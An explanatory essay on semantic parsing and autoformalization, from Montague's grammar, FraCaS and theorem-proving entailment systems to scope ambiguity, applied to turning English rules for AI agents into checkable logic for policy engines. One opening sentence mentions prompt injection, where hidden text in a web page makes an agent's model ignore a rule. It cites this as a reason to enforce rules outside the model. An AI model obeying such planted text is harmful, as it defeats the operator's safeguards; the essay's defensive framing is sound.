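# Translating Written Safety Rules into Logic: Lessons from the History of Semantic Parsing

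## From a written rule to a formula a machine can check

Semantic parsing is the automatic translation of sentences in a human language into a formal language, as a logical formula, a database query or a program. Linguists, logicians and computer scientists have worked on it since about 1970. For much of that time, their goal was to let people query databases in ordinary English. In the 2020s, researchers began using large language models (LLMs) for most semantic parsing. Many researchers now call the task autoformalization, especially when the output goes to a program that checks proofs or looks for contradictions.

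This old task has a new use in AI safety. Companies write the rules for their AI agents in English. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The model may misread a rule, or an attacker may hide text in a web page that makes the model ignore it. Software outside the model can enforce the rule whatever the model does, but only once somebody has turned the rule into a formula. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that reliable translation would also serve approaches such as Guaranteed Safe AI, which treat formal guarantees as essential to safety.

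### One rule and its first formula

An example of an ordinary office rule is "Every deletion of a customer record must be approved by a manager." The formula below is a first attempt to write this rule in predicate logic (also called first-order logic), the standard logic for statements about things and the relations between them.

∀d ∀r ((Deletes(d, r) ∧ CustomerRecord(r)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d)))

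The variables d, r and m stand for an action, a record and a person. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The capitalized words are predicates, which describe one thing or relate two. Manager(m) is true when m is a manager, and Deletes(d, r) is true when the action d deletes r. The formula means that for every d and every r, if d deletes r and r is a customer record, then there is at least one m such that m is a manager and m approved d.

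The English sentence uses the word "a" twice, and the two uses translate differently. "A customer record" falls under ∀ because the rule covers every customer record, while "a manager" falls under ∃ because one approving manager is enough. The formula also does not include the word "must". It describes a company in which everybody obeys the rule, so a single unapproved deletion makes it false. The rule itself stays in force after someone breaks it, though this difference is harmless for many purposes.

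A formula of this kind is the *logical form* of the sentence. It expresses the sentence's meaning in a form a machine can draw inferences from. Engineers also call it a *formal specification*, a formula that states what a system may, must or must not do.

### What a machine can do with the formula

One use is to look for conflicts with other rules. Suppose the company also has a retention rule, under which software deletes every customer record older than seven years without any human approval. With ¬ for "not", that becomes:

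∀r ((CustomerRecord(r) ∧ Old(r)) → ∃d (Deletes(d, r) ∧ ¬∃p Approved(p, d)))

The first rule requires an approval for such a deletion and the second excludes one. A program can find this contradiction, but only if somebody adds the fact that at least one record that old exists. Without that fact, the two formulas do not contradict each other, because both are true in a company that has no such records.

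AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs checks like these on the rules its customers write for AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of faulty rules. A refund rule required the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum at the same time, so it could never allow anything. A discount rule covered orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, so it allowed everything. A ban on refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers cancelled a rule that allowed gold customers refunds under $100.

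The formula can also be used to audit a log. Suppose the log shows that action d17 deleted customer record r204 and that Kim, an analyst, approved it. The formula is false of this log if the log is complete. Otherwise, a manager may have approved d17 without the approval being logged. Audit programs commonly handle this by treating anything missing from the log as false.

The same test can block the deletion if it runs beforehand. AWS's *Temporal policies* has a rule similar to the example: an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. The software records each session's events and checks the condition on every new request. An administrator can have it only log the results at first and switch to enforcement later.

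A deletion rule in this form would differ from the English in small but important ways. The manager would have to approve the deletion before it happened, which the English surely intends but does not state. The approval would also have to come in the same session and at most 24 hours before the deletion, because a condition cannot refer to anything earlier than that. A manager who approved a deletion on Monday would have to approve it again if it was to happen on Wednesday.

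### Solvers, proof assistants and policy engines

An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a set of formulas, which may contain arithmetic such as "refund < 500". It returns "satisfiable" if all of them can be true together, usually with an example situation in which they are, and "unsatisfiable" if they cannot. Sometimes it returns "unknown" or runs out of time; Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every such question in predicate logic. To check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the user enters the premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion. For example, the user could enter the deletion rule, the statement that there are no managers, and the statement that some action deletes a customer record. The result is "unsatisfiable", which means that in a company without managers, no customer record can be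 deleted without breaking the rule.

A *proof assistant* takes a statement and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts or rejects the proof. Modern proof assistants automate many steps, but a person or an AI system usually has to supply the line of argument. Lean is currently the best known. According to its reference manual, a small core program called the kernel only checks finished proofs, so bugs in the tools that help write proofs do not make the result unreliable.

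A *policy engine* takes in a set of formal rules and a request (who wants to use which tool, on what, with which inputs) and returns "allow" or "deny". It is separate from the AI model, which proposes actions for the engine to accept or reject (InfoQ, 2026). AWS's engine denies requests by default, allowing one only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a similar research system that holds each action until it has a verdict, then either releases the action or blocks it and returns feedback to the agent.

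### Valid inference and faithful translation

All of these programs start from formulas, so there are two questions to ask about any result they give. The first is whether the conclusion follows from the formula. This is a question of valid inference, and the programs are very good at it. The second is *faithfulness*, or whether the formula means the same as the text it translates. No solver can settle this second question, because the original rule is in English.

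A classic slip from logic courses shows how far apart the two can come. Someone translating the deletion rule writes an arrow in the last bracket where there should be an "and":

∀d ∀r ((Deletes(d, r) ∧ CustomerRecord(r)) → ∃m (Manager(m) → Approved(m, d)))

In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so m can be anything that is not a manager, including the deleted record itself. (If m must be a person, any employee below manager will do.) The formula therefore allows every deletion, approved or not, and leaves the customer records unprotected. An SMT solver processes it without an error, and every inference drawn from it would be valid. A check for rules that are always true also misses it, because the solver's input does not state that a record cannot be a manager.

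Mathematicians know this problem well. The manual for Lean distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means, and even its strictest checks rely on somebody having stated the theorem correctly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis. A human expert therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

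The same condition applies to rules for AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that existing enforcement systems give strong guarantees, but only if the policy they enforce is correct. It proposes judging correctness by whether the English source and the formal policy agree on what to allow in every state the system can reach. This criterion is clear enough, but someone still has to decide what the English would allow in each state, which is most of the difficulty.

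Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, go further and write that fully formal, automated checking of the match between text and formula "appears impossible even in principle", because the meaning of natural language is informal. They distinguish the equivalence people want from the computable test used in its place, such as comparing a prover's final answer with the known right answer. A language model can judge the match directly, but Brunello and colleagues note that its judgement has no formal guarantee. The practical danger is false assurance, which Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, trace to translations with correct syntax but the wrong meaning.

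### Where the translation can go wrong

The misplaced arrow is a structural error. A human or machine translator has to work out from the grammar how the parts of the sentence fit together. For example, "of a customer record" specifies which deletions the rule covers, and "by a manager" specifies who approves them. Writing Approved(d, m) instead of Approved(m, d) would mean that the deletion approves the manager.

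Ambiguity can remain even when the translator makes no mistakes. The deletion rule is usually read to mean that each deletion needs approval from some manager, who can differ from one deletion to the next. It could also mean that one particular manager must approve every deletion, in which case the formula begins with ∃m. Hardly anyone would read the deletion rule that way, but both readings are plausible for "Every office must keep its backups on a server." If the company meant one shared server, a formula based on the first reading would wrongly permit a different server for each office.

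A human reader can guess what Deletes and Manager mean from their names, but a solver would give the same results if they were called P and Q. Brunello and colleagues therefore hold that a formula can be faithful only relative to a vocabulary whose meanings somebody has stated. For the deletion rule, somebody has to decide whether overwriting a record with blanks counts as deleting it, and whether a deputy counts as a manager. The choice of predicates also limits what a formula can express. Brunello and colleagues give three formulas for "Every student passed some exam", one of which uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam, and so cannot express *which* exam a student passed. Likewise, a predicate HasManagerApproval(d) would shorten the deletion rule, but nobody could then add that the approving manager must not be the person who asked for the deletion.

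The choice of logic limits what any formula can express. The formula above contains neither "must" nor "before". A richer logic comes closer to the English, but Mensfelt and colleagues point out that it makes automated reasoning slower, and in some logics the reasoning cannot always reach an answer. Designers of working systems face this tradeoff too. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write rules for their agents, covers one request at a time and cannot describe a sequence of actions, as InfoQ explains. A rule about an earlier approval therefore needs Dogwood, a newer extension of Cedar.

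The last step is to check the formula against the written rule. The office manager who knows the rule's purpose usually cannot read the formula, and the engineer who can read it may never have asked about that purpose.

### From semantic parsing to autoformalization

Mensfelt and colleagues treat autoformalization as a special case of semantic parsing in which the target language has an exact meaning and rules of proof. Semantic parsing in general can produce any formal output, including a database query or a few lines of code. Researchers first used the word "autoformalization" in 2018 for translating textbook mathematics into the languages of proof assistants, and it has spread slowly to other fields. In the survey of 81 papers by Mensfelt and colleagues, all 32 on mathematics used the word, as did eight of the 30 on logical inference. None of the papers on planning or knowledge representation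 used it, though all of these groups were doing much the same thing. Today the translator is nearly always a large language model. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, calls the task one of specification, "not merely a change of notation", and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) extends the word to the instructions of AI agents.

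Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague began to analyse English with formal logic, and in 1972 Terry Winograd published a program that carried out typed English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks. In 1982 David Warren and Fernando Pereira described a system that turned English questions about geography into logical queries. During the 1990s some researchers designed controlled languages, restricted forms of English that a computer can parse without guessing, while others wrote the first programs that learned to translate from examples. Statistical methods dominated the 2000s, and neural networks dominated the later 2010s. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues used large language models to translate competition problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. Work on company policies followed. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against a policy in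 logical form, and in March 2026 Amazon announced general availability of a service that turns English rules for AI agents into Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). By late November 2026 the home page of Lean carried news of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

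## Building the formula from grammar

A person who knows some logic can write a formula for the deletion rule by thinking about what the sentence means, but a machine needs a procedure for deriving the formula from the words and their grammar. Richard Montague, a logician at the University of California, Los Angeles, published such a procedure for small parts of English in the early 1970s, and linguists still build on it.

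### Montague's change of mind

In a 1964 logic textbook, Montague and his colleague Donald Kalish had written that a systematic study of the logic of ordinary English would be "either extremely laborious or impossible", and that they would not find it rewarding in any case. *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (Caponigro, 2026) traces Montague's change of mind to a seminar he taught in Amsterdam in early 1966, which discussed two recent books. W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* applied logic to English, but without mathematical rigour. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* treated grammar as a formal system but offered little on meaning. Montague seems to have felt that he could do better than either. In August 1967 he told a symposium in Amsterdam that he and his student Hans Kamp had worked out an exact treatment of part of English.

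Three papers followed: *English as a Formal Language* and *Universal Grammar*, both from 1970, and *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English*, which appeared in 1973, two years after Montague's death. *Universal Grammar* begins with the thesis that there is "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". Montague meant that a single mathematical theory can describe the grammar and meaning of both kinds of language, and he could defend this claim only by working out such a description for some part of English.

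### A meaning rule for every grammar rule

In logic, whether "A ∧ B" is true depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true. Montague wanted English to work the same way, with the meaning of a sentence determined by the meanings of its parts and the way the grammar combines them. This principle, called *compositionality*, is demanding because every part that the grammar uses must have a meaning of its own, and every grammar rule needs a partner rule that computes the meaning of the new phrase from the meanings of its pieces.

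The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives an example in which "walk" means the set of individuals who walk and "sing" means the set of those who sing. The grammar rule that forms "walk and sing" is paired with an operation that takes the overlap of the two sets. Anyone in the overlap is also in the first set, so "John walks and sings" entails "John walks" without anyone having to write down that inference separately.

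*Universal Grammar* states the idea as an equation. If F is a grammar operation that joins two expressions a and b, and G is the meaning operation paired with F, then the function g that assigns meanings must satisfy

g(F(a, b)) = G(g(a), g(b))

Mathematicians call such a function a homomorphism. Once somebody has chosen the word meanings and the operations G, exactly one g satisfies the equation, so no phrase or sentence, however long, requires a further choice. (An ambiguous sentence can still have several meanings, because the grammar can build it in several ways.) If a derived formula is wrong, the error is in a word entry, a rule or the grammatical analysis, so an engineer knows where to look.

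Phrases such as "every deletion" were the hard case. A name like "Kim" stands for a person, but it is not obvious what "every deletion" could stand for. Some philosophers had proposed that "every pig" stands for a universal pig, and David Lewis asked what colour that pig would be. In the finished formula, ∀d(Deletion(d) → …), the symbols that come from "every deletion" surround the rest of the sentence instead of forming a unit. Bertrand Russell had met similar cases, and philosophers after him concluded that the grammar of English hides its logic.

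Montague let each of these phrases stand for a set of properties. "Every deletion" stands for the set of properties that all deletions have, "a manager" for the set of properties that at least one manager has, and "Kim" for the set of properties that Kim has. All three phrases now have the same kind of meaning, which the grammar requires because it puts them in the same positions.

### The deletion rule, step by step

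To write such meanings down, Montague used the lambda notation for functions. The term λx.(x + 1) is the function that adds one to whatever it receives. To apply it to 4, one deletes the "λx." and puts 4 in place of x, which gives 4 + 1. The two noun phrases of the simpler sentence "Every deletion must be approved by a manager" look like this:

every deletion: λP.∀d(Deletion(d) → P(d))

a manager: λQ.∃m(Manager(m) ∧ Q(m))

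P and Q are slots for a property. Given a property, the first term returns "every deletion has it" and the second returns "some manager has it". Both terms are built from smaller ones. "Every" is λN.λP.∀d(N(d) → P(d)), where N is a slot for a noun. Filling N with Deletion gives the first term.

The verb has to connect the two. One workable entry for "approved by" is λT.λd.T(λk.Approved(k, d)), in which T is a slot for a whole noun phrase. The machine puts the term for "a manager" in place of T, and then the property λk.Approved(k, d), which belongs to anyone who approved d, in place of Q. What remains is

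approved by a manager: λd.∃m(Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d))

This is a property of actions, the property of having some manager's approval. It fits into the slot P of "every deletion", and the result is a complete formula:

∀d(Deletion(d) → ∃m(Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d)))

Like the handwritten formula, this one leaves out "must". If the grammar adds "a manager" last instead, the same entries produce the odd reading in which one manager approves everything.

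The phrase "of a customer record" works in the same way as "by a manager". With λT.λd.T(λr.Deletes(d, r)) as the entry for "deletion of", the full rule comes out as

∀d(∃r(CustomerRecord(r) ∧ Deletes(d, r)) → ∃m(Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d)))

The handwritten formula began with ∀d ∀r and had no ∃ in front of the record, but it is logically equivalent to the one built from grammar. "If d deletes some customer record, then …" means the same as "for every r, if r is a customer record and d deletes it, then …". So the word "a" has the same meaning both times it appears in this sentence. It contributes ∃, and the first ∃ has the effect of "for every" because it is in the "if" part. Montague's own translations often differ in form from the textbook ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This did not trouble him because he cared about the meaning, which equivalent formulas share.

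The derivation also prevents the misplaced arrow, because a program with the right entry for "a" always produces the "and". But a wrong entry for "a" would cause an error in every rule that contains the word.

### Unicorns, and approvals that do not exist

When applied mechanically, the entry for "a" gives the wrong formula for a sentence like "The agent requested an approval." The formula begins "there is an approval such that …", so a solver would infer that an approval exists, when the agent has only asked for one.

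Montague's example was "John seeks a unicorn". It has the same grammar as "John finds a unicorn", but only the second sentence entails that there are unicorns. (The first also entails this if it means that John is seeking one particular unicorn.) Montague solved the problem by letting "seek" relate John to the meaning of the phrase "a unicorn" instead of to an animal. The ∃ is then inside that meaning, so no rule of inference can derive the existence of unicorns from it.

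If "a unicorn" and "a centaur" stood only for sets of properties, seeking a unicorn would be the same as seeking a centaur. Neither creature exists, so no property belongs to either, and both phrases would stand for the empty set. Montague therefore used the *intension* of the phrase, a function from possible worlds and moments of time to what the phrase stands for there. Some possible world has unicorns but no centaurs, so the two intensions differ. By the same reasoning, a request for an approval differs from a request for a refund, even if no approval or refund ever arrives.

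He gave this treatment to every verb of the type, including "find", so that a single grammar rule could serve them all. But the resulting translation of "John finds a unicorn" was too weak, because it no longer implied that a unicorn exists. He fixed this by adding *meaning postulates*, conditions that a model must satisfy to count as admissible. The postulate for "find" makes finding an ordinary relation between two individuals, so the sentence again implies that a unicorn exists.

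Linguists today usually put such facts in the word's entry. They keep postulates for more general matters, such as the structure of time, and for relations between words. An example of such a relation is ∀d(Erasure(d) → Deletion(d)), which lets a solver apply the deletion rule to log entries labeled "erasure". The grammar cannot supply this formula, so somebody has to write it.

### Fragments, single sentences and unexplained words

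Montague never tried to cover all of English. He kept the fragment in *Universal Grammar* small for simplicity, called it "merely illustrative," and expected that others could extend it. He also treated sentences one at a time, which is a problem for rules that run over several. In "An agent deletes a record. A manager approves it," the scope of the ∃ for the record ends with the first sentence, so "it" has nothing to refer to. Kamp, the student from 1967, dealt with this in 1981 in his discourse representation theory, which keeps a running list of the things a text has mentioned.

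The larger omission is the meaning of ordinary words. The theory specifies exactly what "every", "a" and "and" contribute to a sentence, but it leaves "deletion" as an unexplained symbol. Montague could leave nouns undefined because he wanted to define truth and entailment in general. A company that wants to protect its records has to define what counts as deletion.

### The FraCaS problems

One way to test a theory of meaning that aims to define entailment is to check which entailments it gets right. FraCaS, a consortium of researchers from several European institutions, wrote such a test in the mid-1990s. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) argued that drawing inferences is central to understanding language, and that inference problems are therefore the best way to measure how well a system handles meaning. They also reported that, a quarter of a century after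 Montague, no commercial application had a substantial semantic component and very few research prototypes did.

Each FraCaS problem has one or more premises and a yes-or-no question. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail that no delegate finished the report, because some may have finished it late. The answers differ because one sentence uses "some" and the other uses "no". MacCartney later put the collection into machine-readable form as *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* and counted 346 problems. The answer is "yes" for 180 of them, "don't know" for 94 and "no" for 31. The remaining 41 have more complicated answers, such as "yes, on one reading", or none at all. Words like "every" and "most" are the subject of 80 problems, and time is the subject of 75. Smaller groups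 cover plurals, pronouns, omitted words, adjectives and comparisons.

The problems suit Montague's method well because they depend mostly on grammar and on small words with a fixed logical meaning. When a problem needs a fact about the world, the premises often supply it, as in "All people who are from Sweden are from Scandinavia." Cooper and colleagues knew that this made the test easier than real use. They warned that solving such a problem in isolation may not count for much, and that finding the relevant premises in a long text is a different task.

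### Theorem proving on open text

A handwritten grammar fails on any newspaper sentence it does not cover. In 2004, Johan Bos, then at the University of Edinburgh, and several colleagues addressed this problem with a statistical parser that had learned its grammar from newspaper text annotated by linguists. The parser uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which every word has a category that specifies what it can combine with. The category of a transitive verb, for instance, requires one noun phrase to the verb's right and another to its left. The lambda terms are attached to the categories, so every common noun gets the same pattern, with the noun itself as the name of the predicate. A few hundred categories are therefore enough for most newspaper text, and an unanticipated noun gets a formula like any other. Treating nouns as unexplained symbols is a weakness in a theory of meaning, but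 it allowed the method to scale. Bos developed this work into Boxer, a program that turns the parser's output into the structures of Kamp's discourse representation theory, which other software can convert into predicate logic.

In 2005 Bos and Katja Markert of the University of Leeds entered a system of this kind in the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. The task was to decide, for each of 800 test pairs, whether a short text entails a hypothesis. Half of the pairs were true entailments. Their paper *Combining Shallow and Deep NLP Methods for Recognizing Textual Entailment* describes how the system translated each text and hypothesis into predicate logic and passed them to the theorem prover Vampire. The system added background knowledge from three sources: general axioms, for example about possessives and locations; facts about word meanings from the dictionary database WordNet,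 such as that a dog is an animal; and geographical facts from the CIA's factbook. Vampire then tried to prove that the text and the background knowledge together imply the hypothesis.

The system translated 774 of the 800 pairs (97%) into formulas and searched for a proof for each. It found 30 proofs, of which 23 agreed with the official answers, a *precision* of 77%. Its *recall*, the share of the 400 true entailments that it proved, was about 6%.

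Missing knowledge was the main cause of the low recall. Suppose the text is "Kim, a regional manager, signed off on the erasure of r204" and the hypothesis is "A manager approved the deletion of a customer record." A reader sees the entailment at once, but a prover needs premises stating that signing off on something is approving it, that an erasure is a deletion, and that r204 is a customer record. If any one of these is missing, it finds no proof. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so gaps in background knowledge can prevent proofs but can't invalidate the ones the prover finds. The gaps therefore mostly hurt recall.

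Bos and Markert attribute some of the seven false proofs to how the system treated particular kinds of words, and others to missing knowledge that would have ruled out absurd conclusions. The system proved that Lyon is the capital of France from "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France", and that Einstein was president of Israel from the fact that he was invited to be. A system that reads "gastronomic capital" as "gastronomic and a capital" will presumably read "former manager" as "former and a manager", and accept a former manager's approval where a rule requires a manager's. Bos and Markert note that two facts would have exposed the Lyon error: Paris is the capital of France, and a country has at most one capital. The system never retrieved them because neither sentence mentions Paris. Bos and Markert also say that two of the 23 pairs counted as correctly proved are not, strictly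 speaking, entailments, so that count slightly overstates the system's performance.

For the challenge, they combined the prover with a simple measure of how many words the two sentences share and some other features of the logical analysis. The combination was right on 56.25% of the pairs, compared with 55.5% for word overlap alone and about 50% for guessing. One of the two researchers labelled all 800 pairs by hand and agreed with the official answers on 95% of them, which shows that the task could be done.

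I think logic can still be useful for rules. A company's deletion log uses few terms, so somebody can write the axioms that connect them, which nobody could do for a newspaper.

### Results since 2005

Later logic-based systems kept the high precision and improved on other measures. Abzianidze's *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* describes LangPro, a prover whose formulas stay close to the wording of the sentences, which reduces the chance of translation errors. On another textual entailment dataset, its accuracy was comparable to that of the best systems of the time, and its precision was almost perfect. It was reliable enough to reveal doubtful answers in the dataset.

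*Applied Temporal Analysis* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2021) describes the first system to handle all of FraCaS, 25 years after the collection was published. Other groups had left out the section on time, and often those on pronouns and omitted words too. The system scored 81% on the whole collection and 73% on the problems about time, the best result for a logical system that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis knew of. However, it starts from ready-made syntax trees for the FraCaS sentences, so it never has to parse English or choose between two grammatical analyses. The 81% therefore measures only the step from grammar to formula and the proof after it.

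Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's treatment of time shows how much still depends on postulates. "Smith wrote a novel in 1991" should contradict "Smith wrote it in 1992", but not "Smith wrote a novel in 1992". To get this result, they give each verb a start time and an end time and assume that the same person does the same thing to the same object only once. If "it" is the 1991 novel, the two periods of writing have to be identical, which is impossible because they fall in different years. "A novel" may be a second book, so there is no contradiction. They concede that the assumption is not a law of logic. It holds throughout FraCaS, but it would fail in an audit log if Kim deleted a record, restored it from a backup and deleted it again.

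Large language models have made the missing knowledge much easier to obtain. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) reports results for an earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, which starts from an English explanation of why the hypothesis follows. A language model translates everything into logic, a theorem prover attempts the proof, and the model revises the explanation if the attempt fails. With GPT-4o, the share of explanations that passed the prover rose from 31% at the first attempt to 71% after revision on a set of everyday sentences. On two sets of science questions, it rose from 4% to 26% and from 2% to 13%. Each set had only 100 problems, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The improvement from revision is more interesting, but the easiest way to complete a proof is to add a "fact" that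 simply asserts the conclusion, so somebody still has to check that the added facts are true.

Formulas built from grammar can also help a language model directly. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) compared five language models against ccg-jcomp, a logical system for Japanese sentences such as "A is taller than B". Adding ccg-jcomp's formulas to the prompt could raise the models' accuracy on problems that remained hard even with solved examples.

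The models seem to have more trouble with phrases as the nesting deepens, whereas Montague's procedure is built to work the same way at any depth. *Q-COMP* is a dataset of 14,160 items that test descriptions with one quantifier phrase nested inside another, up to four levels deep. Language models had to pick out the objects that fit a description, or decide whether a description was true of a scene, and they did much worse as the nesting increased. The study takes this as a sign that they do not process such phrases compositionally. A rule about "every deletion of a record of a customer with a complaint against a manager" is nested about as deeply, but the lambda procedure needs only a few more substitutions to handle it.

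## Sentences with more than one reading

Montague's procedure gives the deletion rule two formulas, depending on which noun phrase the grammar adds last. Both derivations follow the grammar correctly, so checking the steps will not show which one the company meant. Leaving out the customer record for brevity, the formulas are:

∀d(Deletion(d) → ∃m(Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d)))

∃m(Manager(m) ∧ ∀d(Deletion(d) → Approved(m, d)))

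The upper formula is the usual any-manager reading, and the lower one is the odd single-manager reading. Linguists call this a *scope ambiguity*, because the readings differ in which of "every" and "a" governs the other. Here is a log with three deletions and two managers:

| Deletion | Ana approved it | Ben approved it |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | yes | no |
| d2 | yes | no |
| d3 | no | yes |

The any-manager reading is true of this log. The single-manager reading is false, since Ana did not approve d3 and Ben approved only d3. If Ana also approves d3, both readings are true. The single-manager reading is stricter. Whenever it is true, the any-manager reading is also true, because a manager who approved everything approved each item.

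It is also awkward to enforce, because the result depends on the order of the requests. A policy engine that took these requests in order would allow d1 and d2 and block d3. If d3 came first, the engine would allow it and block d1 and d2.

Putting "a" at the front of the formula can make a rule weaker instead of stricter. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives the example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." On the usual reading, each rover can stay out of all hazardous areas. If "a" goes in front, the sentence means that there is one particular area, such as a certain crater, that every rover can stay out of, and the rovers may drive into the rest. This second reading is weaker because "never" reverses the effect of putting "a" in front.

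### Other ambiguities in rules

A sentence can also have two readings, even when its scope is clear, because a phrase could modify different words. Linguists call this attachment ambiguity. In "The agent may delete logs and backups older than 90 days," the age limit could apply to both the logs and the backups, or only to the backups. Under the second reading, the agent may delete this morning's logs.

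Mixing "and" with "or" also makes sentences ambiguous. "A refund requires a receipt and a manager's approval or a fault report" could mean that a fault report is enough by itself, or that it replaces only the manager's approval, so the customer still needs the receipt.

A rule with "unless" can leave it unclear what happens in the exceptional case. "The agent deletes a closed account after 30 days unless the customer objects" clearly requires deletion if the customer doesn't object. If the customer does object, the rule could mean that the agent must not delete the account, or only that it doesn't have to.

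"All contractors may not open payroll files" bars every contractor on one reading. On the other, it means that not every contractor has access, though some might. Ambiguous pronouns can be worse. "If a backup differs from the original, the agent must delete it" does not specify whether to delete the backup or the original.

### Layman Allen and the drafting of laws

Lawyers had to deal with ambiguous sentences long before programmers did. Layman Allen (1957) argued in *Symbolic Logic*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, that much litigation over statutes, contracts and wills comes from ambiguities the drafter never noticed.

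One of Allen's examples is section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law. The section lets a seller cancel a sale if the buyer has not received the goods, the buyer has backed out or defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gives notice. A seller who meets all three conditions can clearly cancel, but it is unclear whether each condition is necessary. For example, a seller who gives no notice might have some other way to cancel. Since each condition may or may not be necessary, there are 2³ = 8 readings. Allen preferred the one on which none of the conditions is strictly necessary, partly because another section of the act seemed to offer a different way to cancel. The eight readings do not include those that come from the word "or", which Allen also considered ambiguous each time it appeared in the section.

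Rules for AI agents have the same gap. "An agent may delete a record if a manager approves" does not literally forbid anything. An engine that denies requests by default, as AWS's does, turns the "if" into "only if", even though nobody chose that reading.

Allen's "or" example is a will that reached the House of Lords in 1944. A man had left money for "charitable or benevolent" purposes to be chosen by his executors. English law allowed executors to choose only if all the money had to go to charity. The bequest would have been valid if the will had said "and", but it failed because most of the judges took "or" to include purposes that were benevolent but not charitable.

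Allen's remedy was a layout he called "systematically-pulverized" form. The drafter splits the sentence into simple statements, numbers them, and draws one horizontal line between conditions and result for "if" or two lines for "if and only if". The symbol & means "and", OR means one but not both, and &OR means one or both. Indentation does the work of brackets in arithmetic. One reading of the refund rule would look like this:

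```
1.  The customer has a receipt
&2. 1) a manager has approved the refund
    2) &OR the customer has a fault report
-------------------------------------------
3.  THE AGENT MAY ISSUE THE REFUND
```

A drafter who wants to leave a point open can still write an ordinary "or", so any remaining ambiguity is deliberate. Controlled languages later removed this choice with rules that give each construction only one reading.

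Allen left out ∀ and ∃ because most of his readers would not have known them. His procedure would therefore leave the deletion rule with both of its readings.

### Counting the readings and storing them

A sentence with n quantifiers (words such as "every", "a" and "most") has up to n! readings, one for each order. Two quantifiers give up to 2 readings, three give up to 6 and ten give up to 3,628,800. Grammar excludes some orders. *Computing weakest readings* (Koller and Thater, 2010) uses a sentence denying that "every representative of a company saw a sample", which has five readings instead of six because "a company" is inside the phrase that "every" introduces and cannot combine freely with the rest.

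Large grammars give sentences far more readings than people do. According to Pinkal and Koller's lecture slides *Semantic Theory* (2005), the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, produces about 65,000 readings for "But that would give us all day Tuesday to be there". Sentences in the collection that Koller and Thater used averaged millions of readings, and one had about 4.5 trillion. A few extreme sentences pull that average up. Many of the readings are also logically equivalent, since swapping two neighbouring "a"s doesn't change the meaning, but no program can list trillions of formulas and compare them.

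One solution is to store the parts of the formula without deciding how they fit together. Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), which Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005) set out in *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, does this with labels and slots. In slightly simplified form, the deletion rule becomes:

```
h1: every(d, h2, h3)     h2: deletion(d)
h4: a(m, h5, h6)         h5: manager(m)
h7: approved(m, d)
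```

Each quantifier has one slot for the things it ranges over and another for what is true of them. Slots h2 and h5 are already filled with "deletion" and "manager", while h3 and h6 are open. Putting h4 into h3 and h7 into h6 gives the any-manager reading. Putting h1 into h6 and h7 into h3 gives the single-manager reading. Any other combination leaves a part unused or uses one twice. The structure grows only with the length of the sentence, even when the number of readings grows much faster. Copestake and colleagues show that adding "probably" to a sentence with two quantifiers raises the number of readings from two to six, and "must" should have the same effect on the deletion rule.

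They had machine translation partly in mind, where a program can often avoid choosing a reading because the translated sentence is ambiguous in the same way. A policy engine has to choose, because it must allow or block d3. Fox and Lappin (2010), in *Expressiveness and Complexity in Underspecified Semantics*, point out that unpacking all the readings brings back the combinatorial explosion. They also cite a result that most such formalisms are incomplete, meaning that if context rules out some readings, there may be no structure that represents exactly the remaining ones.

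Koller and Thater avoid listing every reading by computing only the weakest ones, meaning those for which the sentence has no weaker reading. Their method took under 20 milliseconds per sentence and left 4.5 readings on average, with at most two for over 80% of the sentences. If the sentence is true in the sense the writer meant, at least one of the weakest readings is also true, so they are a cautious basis for drawing conclusions from a text. They are risky for enforcement, because a company that meant the single-manager rule but enforced the any-manager rule would let d3 through.

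### Whether language models notice

A language model that translates a rule usually returns one formula. The early tests asked whether it could produce the others.

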